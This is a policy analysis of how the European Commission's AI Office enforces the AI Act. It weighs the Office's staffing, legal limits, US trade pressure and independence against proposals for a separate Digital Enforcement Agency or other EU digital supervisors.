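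The AI Office has had trouble recruiting, and pay is only one reason. Transformer found that it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far less than leading AI companies pay, and that hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but in July 2026 it was about 15 short of that target. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and pay more than the usual civil service rates. By August 2025 it had about 250 employees, around 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office to work there.

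### The Digital Markets Act as a comparison

The Commission has a longer enforcement record under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest online platforms to treat competitors and business users fairly. The law calls these companies gatekeepers, and six of the seven are American. As with the AI Act, the Commission itself imposes the fines.

In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a 2026 brief for the Italian institute IAI, Küsters counted official documents about the law before and after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. The total rose by 18 per cent, from 3.44 to 4.05 documents a month. Press releases increased by 42 per cent, but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37 per cent, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Records of workshops with outside groups also fell, from twelve to four. In Küsters's view, the Commission now communicates more but does less to bind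 companies.

The fall in the monthly rate of decisions is less striking in absolute numbers. The first period lasted 10.5 months and the second 16.5, and the rates imply about 14 decisions in each period. At a constant rate, the same 28 decisions would have split into roughly 11 and 17. If each decision had been equally likely to fall in any month, chance would produce a split at least this far from the expected one about a quarter of the time. Küsters writes that the figures are consistent with political influence but do not prove it. He adds that the process may have matured or the Commission may have lacked staff.

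Küsters writes that by May 2026 the Commission had prepared a substantial fine against Google for favouring its own services in search results, but had not issued it. Press reports said the commissioners had intervened because of American diplomatic pressure. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. The reported delay meant that Google's competitors had to wait longer for this change.

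The Commission had also fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, three months after Trump's return to office. These decisions show that it is willing to punish American companies during a trade dispute, though the dispute may still lead the commissioners to choose a convenient moment or a smaller sum.

This record is a better test of foreign pressure than of the conflict between the Commission's roles as promoter and regulator, because the Commission promotes AI much more actively than it promotes search engines or app stores. Küsters argues that the two problems overlap, since the Commission needs the American companies it regulates to invest under the AI Continent Action Plan while their government threatens tariffs. He also warns that the AI Office is exposed to the same political influence because it is part of the Commission.

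### Five explanations for the caution so far

The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December. There are at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once. The table lists the evidence that would support each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Industrial priorities | The AI Office spares a developer that matters to a Commission programme, such as Domyn or a large gigafactory customer, but pursues a similar breach elsewhere |
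| Few staff | Cases move slowly for every developer, and speed up once the Office has more experts and its own test environments |
| Limits of the law before a model's release | The Office acts on breches involving released models but drops its questions about test incidents on legal advice |
| US pressure | Cases against American developers stall during trade talks while those against Chinese and European developers continue |
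| Short time since August | The Commission opens proceedings in 2027, based on the answers it collected in 2026 |

The Commission has had little time to enforce the AI rules, which easily explains why it has imposed no fines. Under the Digital Markets Act, it took thirteen months to go from opening its first investigations in March 2024 to imposing its first fines in April 2025. At the same pace, a case against an AI developer that began in December 2026 would end in January 2028.

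Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the absence of proceedings. The Commission opened those first cases against gatekeepers in the same month that their duties began to apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission had a year to prepare before it could enforce them. But checking whether a platform steers users to its own services is simpler than judging whether a company properly assessed the dangers of a new model, and the serious incidents became public only in July. Spending a few months asking questions first is reasonable. The explanation will be less convincing if the Office is still asking questions in the summer of 2027.

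The AI Act limits what the Commission can do about the incidents, but how far is uncertain. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reported that lawyers have argued this puts the incidents beyond its reach. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has claimed more broadly that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models (Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*). The official's account is easier to reconcile with the exemption. It also fits the November question about which incidents happened in Europe, since the answers could help to show an effect on the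 EU market.

The exemption should matter less if a developer was already selling the model in the EU when the incident happened. Stan describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's flagship. For such a model, the Commission could ask whether the company's continuing duties to reduce risks and protect the model covered its internal tests. No court has ruled on these questions, so a cautious legal service might well want more facts before the Commission opens a case. Legal doubt would not explain a delay in acting on missing training-data summaries, because the duty to publish them applies to models already on the market.

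There is good evidence that the Office is short of staff, and this fits what it has done. Sending written questions takes less staff time than testing a model for weeks, and the Office was still building its test environments in September. But the shortage depends partly on the Commission's priorities, because the Commission decides how many posts to request and how to divide the existing ones, although Parliament and the Council must approve the budget. If the Commission soon found more people for its AI investment programmes but not for the two enforcement units, the lack of enforcement staff would be evidence of a role conflict.

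The requests so far give little support to the idea that US pressure explains the caution. The Office sent its most detailed questions to two American companies, a few months after Trump's threat over the Google fine. But asking questions carries little political risk for the Commission, so any effect of US pressure is more likely to show when the commissioners have to vote on a fine or an order to restrict a model.

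The August requests also went to European companies, which counts slightly against the suspicion that the Commission protects its own industrial champions. But the list of recipients is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes Mistral or Domyn. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in October, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. Google could conceivably become an anchor customer for a gigafactory, so a critic could read this as favouritism. A simpler explanation is that the Office began with the two companies whose break-ins were most serious and best known. If it never asks Google similar questions about a comparable incident, favouritism will become a more plausible explanation.

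The Commission has had little time and too few staff, which explains most of its enforcement record so far. Legal doubt is a further reason for its caution over the test incidents. There is no clear sign that its wish to promote AI has changed a decision in the four months since August, but it has made few decisions in which such a change could have shown.

Inaction is hard to prove wrong because outsiders rarely see the evidence, as Bruegel pointed out. Küsters describes the legal difficulty. The courts let the Commission choose its cases as long as it applies objective criteria consistently and gives reasons, and under competition law they have held that nobody can force it to open one. A decision that mainly served another purpose, such as trade policy, could count as a misuse of powers, but the challenger would need strong proof, probably internal Commission documents. If the Office doesn't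 open a case after its November questions, outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI and Anthropic gave satisfactory answers or whether someone senior preferred not to pursue them.

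## What independence means in EU law

EU law requires the Commission and the national authorities that enforce the AI Act to be independent, but in different ways. The Commission must be independent of governments and other outside bodies. Under some EU laws, national authorities must also be free from instructions by their own government. No law gives the AI Office similar protection from the Commission's own leaders.

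### Five parts of independence

Formal independence has at least five parts that outsiders can check: freedom from instructions, protection against dismissal, a separate budget, separate staff, and the power to take binding decisions. Two EU agencies are useful for comparison. ESMA supervises credit rating agencies and some other financial companies. AMLA, created in 2024, will supervise large financial groups to prevent money laundering.

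The AI Act does not stop anyone in the Commission from giving the AI Office instructions about a case. Under the EU's staff rules, an official who considers an order irregular can object and ask for it in writing. If someone more senior confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An order to postpone a case until after a trade summit is very unlikely to be manifestly illegal.

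According to Bruegel, ESMA's chair has a five-year term, renewable once, and can lose the post only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The AI Office's director has no such protection. The Commission can transfer her to another post in the interests of the service without showing that she did anything wrong.

In 2024, Novelli and colleagues pointed out that member states had to give their national authorities adequate resources, while the Commission had no such duty towards the AI Office. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has partly closed this gap. Besides the recital on resources, it added a paragraph to Article 64 of the AI Act, under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. This duty is binding, but it is subject to the EU's normal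 budget procedure, and the paragraph does not define "adequate".

ESMA and AMLA also charge fees to the companies they supervise, which makes them less dependent on the annual budget. Developers of general-purpose models pay no such fee. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on the AI systems it supervises, but fines for those systems go into the EU's general budget, so the Office cannot raise its income by imposing more of them. Fees also carry a risk, since the link between lobbying and leniency in American bank supervision was strongest at the supervisor funded by the banks' fees.

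The Office's permanent officials are Commission staff, and their promotions depend on the Commission. An investigator may later want a job in a unit that funds AI. Japan's nuclear regulator tries to avoid this problem with its no-return rule.

Under the Act's definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. So when the Omnibus's new articles provide that "the AI Office" adopts decisions and fines the providers of certain AI systems, they give those powers to the Commission, although they appear to give them to the Office.

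The AI Office therefore has none of the five protections in full. Its specialists may still be independent in practice, but only as long as their superiors choose not to interfere.

### Stricter rules for national authorities

National authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", according to the European Commission's *Article 70*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act. Member states must review the authorities' resources every year and report on them to the Commission every two years.

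Other digital laws are stricter. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, national data protection authorities must act with complete independence and may neither seek nor take instructions. They must have their own staff and a separate budget, and a government can dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. The Digital Services Act also requires the national authorities that coordinate its enforcement to be completely independent, and forbids them to take instructions from any other public authority.

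In 2010 the Commission won a court case against Germany to defend such rules, under the law that preceded the GDPR. Germany's regional governments oversaw the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. The Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence breached the requirement of independence, because an authority might adapt its decisions in advance to what its overseers wanted. It added that a regional government might favour companies important to the region's economy. Critics of the AI Office have a similar worry about the Commission.

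Zenner and Koomen call it ironic that the Commission itself faces no equivalent requirement. Lawmakers added no independence clause when they revised the AI Office's powers and resources in the Omnibus. The AI Act provides for an independent supervisor at EU level only when EU institutions use AI themselves, in which case the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees them.

The different treatment has a reasonable explanation. EU lawmakers feared that national governments would protect their own companies, and the Commission was supposed to be the neutral body above those governments. This explanation was more convincing before the Commission began selecting a European AI model and giving it computing time.

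However, copying Article 70 into the rules for the AI Office would not remove the conflict between promoting and regulating AI. The article does not forbid national authorities from promoting AI, and other parts of the Act require them to run regulatory sandboxes that foster innovation. Critics who want to separate the two tasks need a stricter model, such as the EU's nuclear safety directive, which requires regulators to be functionally separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

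### The Commission's independence under the EU Treaty

Defenders of the current arrangement can cite Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes the Commission "completely independent" and bars its members from taking instructions from any government or other institution, body, office or entity. The Treaty ranks above ordinary EU laws, so in this respect the Commission has stronger protection than a national AI authority. If the French government told Virkkunen to drop a case against Mistral, she would breach the Treaty by obeying.

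But Article 17(3) protects the Commission only from outsiders. It does not protect an investigator from a commissioner, or a commissioner from the Commission's president, who can require any commissioner to resign. Article 17(1) requires the Commission to promote the general interest of the Union, oversee the application of EU law and manage programmes, without ranking these tasks. If the Commission postponed a fine to protect its own investment programme, it would be putting one task ahead of another without taking instructions from anyone.

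Zenner and Koomen write that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally ordered a delay to the fine against Google over its search results. If so, a legal challenge under Article 17(3) would be difficult, because the order would have come from inside the Commission. Even if she was worried about American retaliation, giving in to a threat is not clearly the same as taking an instruction.

### Alerts, questions and court cases

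The scientific panel is the closest of the existing checks on the Commission to the technical work. The Commission recruited 60 independent experts for it. They may not work for a model developer or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

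The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority must agree to send it, which takes 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. According to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It then decides whether to request information, evaluate the model, order measures or close the alert.

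An alert puts a warning on record, so an inquiry after an accident could examine what the Commission decided to do about it. But the Commission is free not to act. Article 90 of the AI Act requires it to tell the AI Board, where the member states are represented, about the measures it takes, but not about alerts it closes. The experts' two-year terms are also renewable, so those who want to stay have some reason not to annoy the Commission, though most presumably have careers elsewhere.

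The Commission has to answer questions from members of the European Parliament. Virkkunen's answers in June 2026, for example, made the size of the AI Safety unit public. Such questions help members check resources and general policy, but they do not give them access to case files. Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry, and Bruegel notes that in November 2025 the Socialists and Democrats group reportedly asked for one on the enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Parliament's strongest power is to dismiss the Commission by two-thirds of the votes cast, but this removes the whole College, which is out of proportion to one neglected case. Members also have national industries to defend, so they may press for leniency as well as action.

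The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. But this review mainly protects developers. Someone harmed by a model usually cannot challenge the developer's fine as too low, because private parties can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. The Court may increase a fine, but in practice only after the developer has challenged it, and a developer that received a low fine has little reason to risk an increase.

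### How much power an agency may have

Moving decisions out of the Commission would raise the question of how much discretion EU law lets an agency have. The limits come from the Meroni doctrine, which began with a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme to steady the price of scrap. It left the finances to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged an order to pay its contribution, and the Court annulled the order in 1958. Its reasoning had three main steps:

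1. The High Authority could not pass on wider powers than it had itself. It had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, while the two bodies did not.
2. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could review against objective criteria.
3. It could not delegate a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy. That would shift responsibility to bodies that the Treaty had not made responsible, and upset the balance between the institutions.

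The Court relaxed this in the Short Selling judgment of January 2014. EU lawmakers had allowed ESMA to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers typically borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that the power to ban this gave the agency too much discretion, but the Court disagreed. Unlike the bodies in the Meroni case, ESMA was an EU body created by lawmakers. It could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it. The Court accepted that ESMA had some discretion, because the decisions required technical expertise and judges could check whether the agency had met the conditions.

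Lawmakers have since gone further. AMLA will choose 40 high-risk financial groups to supervise directly and will be able to fine them. But the Court relied on Meroni again in June 2024, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, so Bruegel goes too far in concluding that the doctrine "has been superseded". The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had drawn up the plan for dealing with the bank, and the Commission had endorsed it. The Court held that the plan became binding only through the Commission's endorsement, so investors had to challenge the Commission's decision. The Commission may therefore still have to approve agency decisions that involve wide discretion.

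This creates a difficulty for advocates of an independent AI agency. Independence matters most where an official has a lot of discretion, since there is little room for favouritism in checking whether a document exists. But the more discretion a decision involves, the harder it is to delegate to an agency.

### Three decisions under the AI Act

Mario Mariniello, who wrote Bruegel's policy brief, considers the legal risk fairly low for the AI Act because he thinks the Act mainly regulates products, and that checking whether AI systems and general-purpose models conform to it involves little discretion. That claim can be tested against three of the Commission's most important decisions about general-purpose models.

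Designating a model as having systemic risk requires little judgement if its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold. Below the threshold, the Commission considers criteria from an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. The annex does not weight these criteria, so two competent authorities could disagree about the same model. An agency could probably still take this decision, since AMLA will also select the companies it supervises, and the developer could ask the Court to review the decision. But the agency could not change the threshold by delegated act, because the treaties reserve delegated acts for the Commission.

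Judging whether a developer's safety measures suffice is much harder. Article 55 does not state how much systemic risk may remain. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack in 30 per cent of attempts, and new safeguards cut this to 5 per cent. Tests can measure both rates, but whether 5 per cent is acceptable depends on how much damage the attack would do, how useful the model is, and who should bear the remaining risk. Of the three decisions, this one is closest to the policy-making that Meroni forbids agencies to do. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by writing more precise criteria into the Act, or by leaving the Commission to set the acceptable level of risk while the agency checks individual models against it.

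The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a ceiling on fines and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the developer has made. The Commission may fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion any amount up to €600 million, or not fine it at all. This is a wide range, but ESMA already fines companies, and the Court can correct the amount. Lawmakers could also narrow the range, as they did for credit rating agencies by listing the possible infringements, setting a basic amount for each and adding multipliers for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

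Mariniello's claim therefore holds for many of the documentation duties under Article 53, but not for Article 55. He partly concedes this in an endnote, writing that the duty to reduce systemic risk "may entail some discretion". His claim also leaves out the Commission's choice of which cases to open. A conflict between its roles could do harm there without producing any decision for a court to review.

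### Trade threats against an enforcer that cannot yield

Mariniello uses a simple game to explain how independence could help against trade threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to impose a tariff. If the EU enforces its rules, it gains *B* and the US loses *L*. A tariff starts a trade war, in which the EU loses *D_EU* and the US loses *D_US*. He assumes that *B* is greater than *L*, and that *D_EU* is greater than *B*, so the EU loses more in a trade war than it gains from enforcement.

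The table shows his payoffs, with the EU's first in each pair. The numbers are invented for illustration, using B = 10, L = 6, D_EU = 15 and D_US = 8.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | (B − D_EU, −L − D_US) = (−5, −14) | (B, −L) = (10, −6) |
| EU does not enforce | (−D_EU, −D_US) = (−15, −8) | (0, 0) |

If each side chooses what is best for itself, the EU enforces and the US imposes no tariff. The EU gains 10 by enforcing and the US saves 8 by not imposing a tariff, regardless of what the other side does.

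A credible threat changes this. Suppose the US commits itself to imposing a tariff whenever the EU enforces, even if the tariff also hurts the US, and the EU believes it. The EU can then either enforce and suffer a trade war, which gives it −5, or do nothing, which gives it 0. It does nothing, and the threat improves the US's result from −6 to 0.

If an independent agency is responsible for enforcement, the EU's political leaders can no longer offer to drop the case, so the bottom row of the table disappears. The US then gets −14 with a tariff and −6 without one. Since the threat can no longer stop the case, Mariniello expects the US to eventually stop carrying it out. As an example, he cites the US State Department's threat in January 2026 to retaliate over an investigation of the social network X by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The British government does not control Ofcom's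 investigations, so it could not have offered to stop this one. The example shows that an independent regulator still attracts threats, but it does not show that those threats fail.

The model's result also depends on assuming that the US responds differently to the two enforcers. If the Commission enforces the rules, the US carries out its threat even if this hurts it, but if an agency does, the US eventually gives up because retaliation hurts it too much. If it did not give up, the EU would be left with −5, worse than the 0 it would have had by yielding. Mariniello himself cites the 2025 US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as a self-defeating measure that the US took anyway. He notes that a February 2026 Supreme Court ruling prevents the administration from imposing such tariffs without Congress, but the administration can still retaliate against foreign measures that it considers discriminatory.

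A further weakness is that the US could demand a change in the law instead of an end to the case. The game can be extended to include this. Let *k* be the political cost to the EU of weakening the law. If the US promises to drop the tariff in return, the EU gets −k by giving in and B − D_EU by standing firm. It gives in if

k < D_EU − B,

which means if *k* is below 5 with the numbers above. An agency helps to the extent that changing a law is harder than dropping a case. The Commission can drop a case by itself, whereas amending the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. But that may not be hard enough, since the AI Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months.

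The Commission can make some concessions before a law exists. Two of Mariniello's examples of the Commission yielding to American pressure happened at this stage. In 2021 it suspended work on a digital levy, and in 2024 it removed the sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. An independent enforcement agency would not have prevented either decision, because the Commission would still have been responsible for proposing the rules.

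## Proposals for an independent supervisor

Proposals for an AI supervisor outside the Commission predate the AI Act. Parliament asked for one in 2023 but did not get it. The later proposals go further by giving an agency the power to fine developers, though they differ on which laws it should enforce and which powers the Commission should keep.

### Parliament's independent AI Office

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 left enforcement to national authorities, with an AI Board to coordinate them. In late 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading Parliament's work on the law, suggested replacing the Board with an AI Office. PYMNTS, summarising a Euractiv report, said the Office would have its own legal personality, funding and staff but would not quite be a full EU agency. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them was responsible for a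 case, the Office would have had three months to issue a binding decision.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the Office as an independent EU body, based in Brussels and accountable to Parliament and the Council. The Commission would have sat on the management board alongside the member states, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

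This Office would have been independent of the Commission but would have had little power over developers. Its tasks were to advise, monitor how consistently authorities applied the law, mediate between them and coordinate joint investigations. National authorities would have imposed the fines. Some supporters wanted the body to do more than regulate. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, backed the idea in *The case for an EU AI Agency* partly because an agency could help small firms find funding and investment. An agency with that task would also have had to both promote and regulate AI.

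Conservative members of Parliament resisted an AI agency early on because of its cost, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* adds that some member states also resisted one. The member states' negotiating position kept the AI Board. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Parliament and the Council added rules for general-purpose models, which needed an enforcer at EU level within a few years. A new agency would have needed a seat, a board and a budget first. The Commission could create an office from its existing staff by its own decision, and did so less than seven weeks after the political agreement of December 2023.

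Cost and speed therefore probably explain the outcome better than any belief that the Commission would be more impartial. Parliament gave up the Office's independence, but the final law gave the EU much stronger powers over developers than Parliament's version had. The negotiators postponed the question of an agency to a 2029 review.

### ESMA and AMLA as models

Most of the later plans borrow from the financial supervisors ESMA and AMLA, which can investigate and fine companies directly. The table relies mainly on Bruegel's account of the two agencies.

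| | ESMA | AMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair | the Council, after Parliament's approval | the Council, from a Commission list that Parliament has scrutinised |
| Who decides on fines | the Board of Supervisors, made up of the heads of national regulators | the Executive Board, made up of the chair and five full-time members |
| Who pays | supervised companies, national regulators and the EU budget | supervised companies and the EU budget |
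| Staff | several hundred | slightly more than 400 planned, half of them for direct supervision |
| Time to set up | began work about five weeks after its founding law | about four years from its founding in June 2024 |

Bruegel writes that ESMA's Board of Supervisors appoints the chair, but since a 2019 reform the Board has only drawn up the shortlist. When ESMA suspects a breach, its executive director appoints an independent investigating officer for that case, and the Board decides on the officer's findings. This separates investigation from decision, but the Board's voting members all run national authorities and may consider the interests of companies from their own countries. AMLA's Executive Board avoids much of this problem because its members have no other job. AMLA is therefore the more suitable model for AI, where a few member states have a developer to protect.

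ESMA could start quickly because it took over from an existing committee of national regulators. AMLA had no such predecessor, so a task force inside the Commission has been choosing its offices and recruiting its staff. If an AI agency were set up like AMLA, the Commission would recruit its first employees, even though the agency was supposed to be independent of the Commission.

### The Digital Enforcement Agency

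The most detailed plan that covers frontier developers is by Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen, published on 1 September 2026. Zenner runs the parliamentary office of Axel Voss, and Koomen is an independent analyst. Both write in a personal capacity.

The plan has three steps. First, in 2027, the EU would set up a forum, modelled on a British one, in which its digital regulators share information and write joint guidance. The forum could not take binding decisions. Second, during the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would create a Digital Enforcement Agency (DEA) with power to investigate and fine. Third, in the long run, a change to the EU treaties would give the DEA a firmer legal basis and add independent authorities for competition, cybersecurity and telecoms. A treaty change needs the agreement of all 27 member states, so the plan depends mostly on the DEA.

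The DEA would grow out of the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, HaDEA. An executive agency is a body the Commission creates for a limited period to manage spending programmes. HaDEA has offices in Brussels, a personnel department and an accounting system, and Zenner and Koomen think few people would fight to keep it as it is. Its predecessor began with public health in 2005, took on consumer and agricultural programmes in 2014, and swapped some of its tasks for digital technology, industry and space in 2021.

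Zenner and Koomen say this route requires "no standalone legislative proposal", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. An executive agency cannot enforce the law against companies, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass a founding act for the DEA and amend the AI Act and several other digital laws. Using HaDEA would save some administrative work but hardly any legislation. HaDEA also spends public money on technology, including digital technology, which is part of what critics want to keep separate from enforcement. Zenner and Koomen would move its programmes to other agencies, but the separation would be real only if the programmes moved before the first investigation began.

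The DEA would enforce the AI Act for general-purpose models, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). It would also intervene in some cross-border data cases when the Commission found that national enforcement had failed. An executive board copied from AMLA's would decide on infringements and fines. The Commission would propose candidates for the chair and the five other full-time seats, and the Council would appoint them with Parliament's approval. Serving politicians and Commission officials from head of unit upwards could not become chair. A Commission representative would attend board meetings without a vote.

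Unlike the AI Office, the DEA would have deadlines for every stage of a case, including the decision to open it. Zenner and Koomen suggest using the 12 to 15 months that the EU has introduced for cross-border privacy cases. If the DEA missed a deadline, it would have to tell an independent oversight board, and continued delay could bring the matter before a board of appeal or the EU's General Court. This would help with the Commission's main weakness, that nobody can force it to act. But a deadline for opening a case has to run from an event, such as a referral from a national authority. If nobody referred a problem, the DEA could overlook it as easily as the Commission can.

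Companies would pay part of the cost. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a fee for supervision under the DSA, and Zenner and Koomen would redirect it to the DEA and add fees under other laws that have none. They cite a 2025 report that the fee had brought in €58 million. That is about €123,000 for each of 470 employees, roughly the number they propose, and it would have to cover salaries, offices and the computers for testing models. The DSA fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income. A fee for AI developers with the same ceiling would raise nothing from a developer that was losing money, even if its models were dangerous.

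### Where the figure of 450 to 500 staff comes from

Zenner and Koomen start from AMLA, which will have about 400 staff for 40 financial groups, or ten per group. They divide the DEA's work into four fields and apply this ratio to the number of companies in each.

| Field | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers and competition in digital markets | 7 | 70 |
| Online safety and systemic risk on platforms | about 17–18 | 180 |
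| General-purpose AI models and data | about 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | about 7–8 | 80 |
| Total | 41–47, with repeats | 470 |

Many companies are counted more than once. Google, for example, is a gatekeeper, runs very large platforms and develops AI models. Counting them repeatedly is defensible, since an expert on app stores is of little use in judging whether a model can help with cyberattacks. But Zenner and Koomen count only 20 to 24 separate companies, so the DEA would have about 20 staff for each, twice AMLA's ratio. If the DEA counted each company once, as AMLA does, and used the same ratio, it would have 200 to 240 staff.

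For AI models, however, 140 people may be too few. The figure also covers staff who enforce data law, and only half of AMLA's employees will supervise companies directly. If the same split applied at the DEA, 70 of the 140 would work on cases, about as many as the 72 people already in the AI Office's two main enforcement units in July 2026. The DEA might then have no more people working on AI cases than the Commission has now. The 140 would be nearly four times the 36 people whom Stan counted in the AI Office's model evaluation unit, but that compares a whole field of work with a single unit. Voss, Zenner's employer, has asked for at least 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone.

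The number of companies is also uncertain. More than 30 received the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026. Ten staff for each would mean over 300 people. Smaller developers need much less supervision than that, but someone must still check their documentation and copyright policies.

AMLA has not tested the ratio, because it will not be fully operational until about 2028. Its staff will supervise banks and other financial companies, which authorities have examined for decades, whereas methods for evaluating frontier models are still changing. The estimate of 140 is a reasonable starting point for negotiating a budget, but it is weak evidence of how many staff are needed to investigate a frontier developer.

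Most of the DEA's staff would come from the Commission. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 to transfer from the teams that enforce the three laws and another 100 to 150 to come from national authorities, civil society and industry. The 350 is a planned number that the Commission had not yet reached. The transfer would preserve expertise, but the transferred staff would also bring habits learned under their old management, as many of the American nuclear regulator's staff did in 1975.

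### What the Commission would keep

Under the plan, the Commission would still decide which models count as posing systemic risk. Zenner and Koomen want this partly for political reasons and partly because the Meroni doctrine makes it risky to let an agency make decisions that involve wide discretion. They also argue that keeping these decisions separate from technical enforcement would protect enforcement from political choices about whom the rules cover.

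The DEA could investigate a designated developer without asking the Commission. But if the Commission had declined to designate a model below the computing threshold, the DEA could not apply the strictest safety duties to it. EUROPA, the winner of the Commission's own competition, might be such a model. The Commission would still decide whether to designate it, and would still have an interest in its success.

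The Commission would also keep its policy functions, presumably including guidelines and the approval of codes of practice, both of which affect what counts as compliance. The chair's five-year term would be renewable once, so a chair seeking reappointment would have reason to stay on good terms with the Commission, which draws up the list of candidates, and with the governments that make the appointment. A single, longer term would remove this incentive and have few drawbacks.

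One remedy for the designation problem would be to let the DEA propose a designation and require the Commission to publish its reasons if it refused. The Commission would keep the final decision, so the change should raise few problems under Meroni, but Parliament, journalists or a later inquiry could examine the published reasons.

### Broader and narrower agencies

CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the same three fields of Commission enforcement as the DEA. The agency would work with merged national digital regulators, much as the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks with national authorities. In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), CERRE presented the agency as a possible answer to weak coordination and fragmented enforcement, which CERRE said had held back reforms to make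 Europe more competitive. By June 2026, CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) listed a "European System of Digital Regulators" among its options.

CERRE's members include companies that the agency would supervise. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Qualcomm supported the project behind *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli, 2026), as did the Irish and Greek communications regulators. The report states that the members bear no responsibility for its contents. Large companies could gain from a strong agency because dealing with one regulator costs less than dealing with dozens, so their support does not show that the agency would be lenient. A more important difference from the DEA is CERRE's purpose, which is to align regulation better with industrial policy, whereas critics of the Commission's double role want more distance between the two.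 An agency with a duty to improve competitiveness could be independent of the Commission and still hesitate to act against a developer that Europe wanted to attract.

Mario Mariniello of Bruegel argued for a separate authority in general terms in *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). By March 2026 he had narrowed the proposal to an agency for the DSA, leaving the AI Act with the Commission for now. He estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 people to supervise 21 very large platforms and search engines, again based on AMLA, and that setting it up would take three to four years. The Commission would designate the platforms and set the broad principles for reducing risk, while the agency would define the technical measurements, run investigations and impose fines.

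Even this agency would deal with at least one frontier developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. Mariniello's agency would therefore supervise ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Office supervised the models behind it. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who already sees a gap between the Commission's two teams and wants them to develop a shared method for assessing risks. Under Mariniello's plan, the teams would belong to different institutions. OpenAI would then answer both to an agency with no role in industrial policy and to the AI Office, which has a large one. Outsiders could at least compare how the two treated the company.

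### Changes inside the Commission

The Commission could separate enforcement from promotion without a new agency. At present the AI Office's director is the lowest-ranking person responsible for both. If the enforcement units had their own directorate, the lowest-ranking person responsible for both would be the director-general of DG CONNECT. If the units moved to a department under a different commissioner, only the College as a whole would be responsible for both. The Commission could make either change itself within months.

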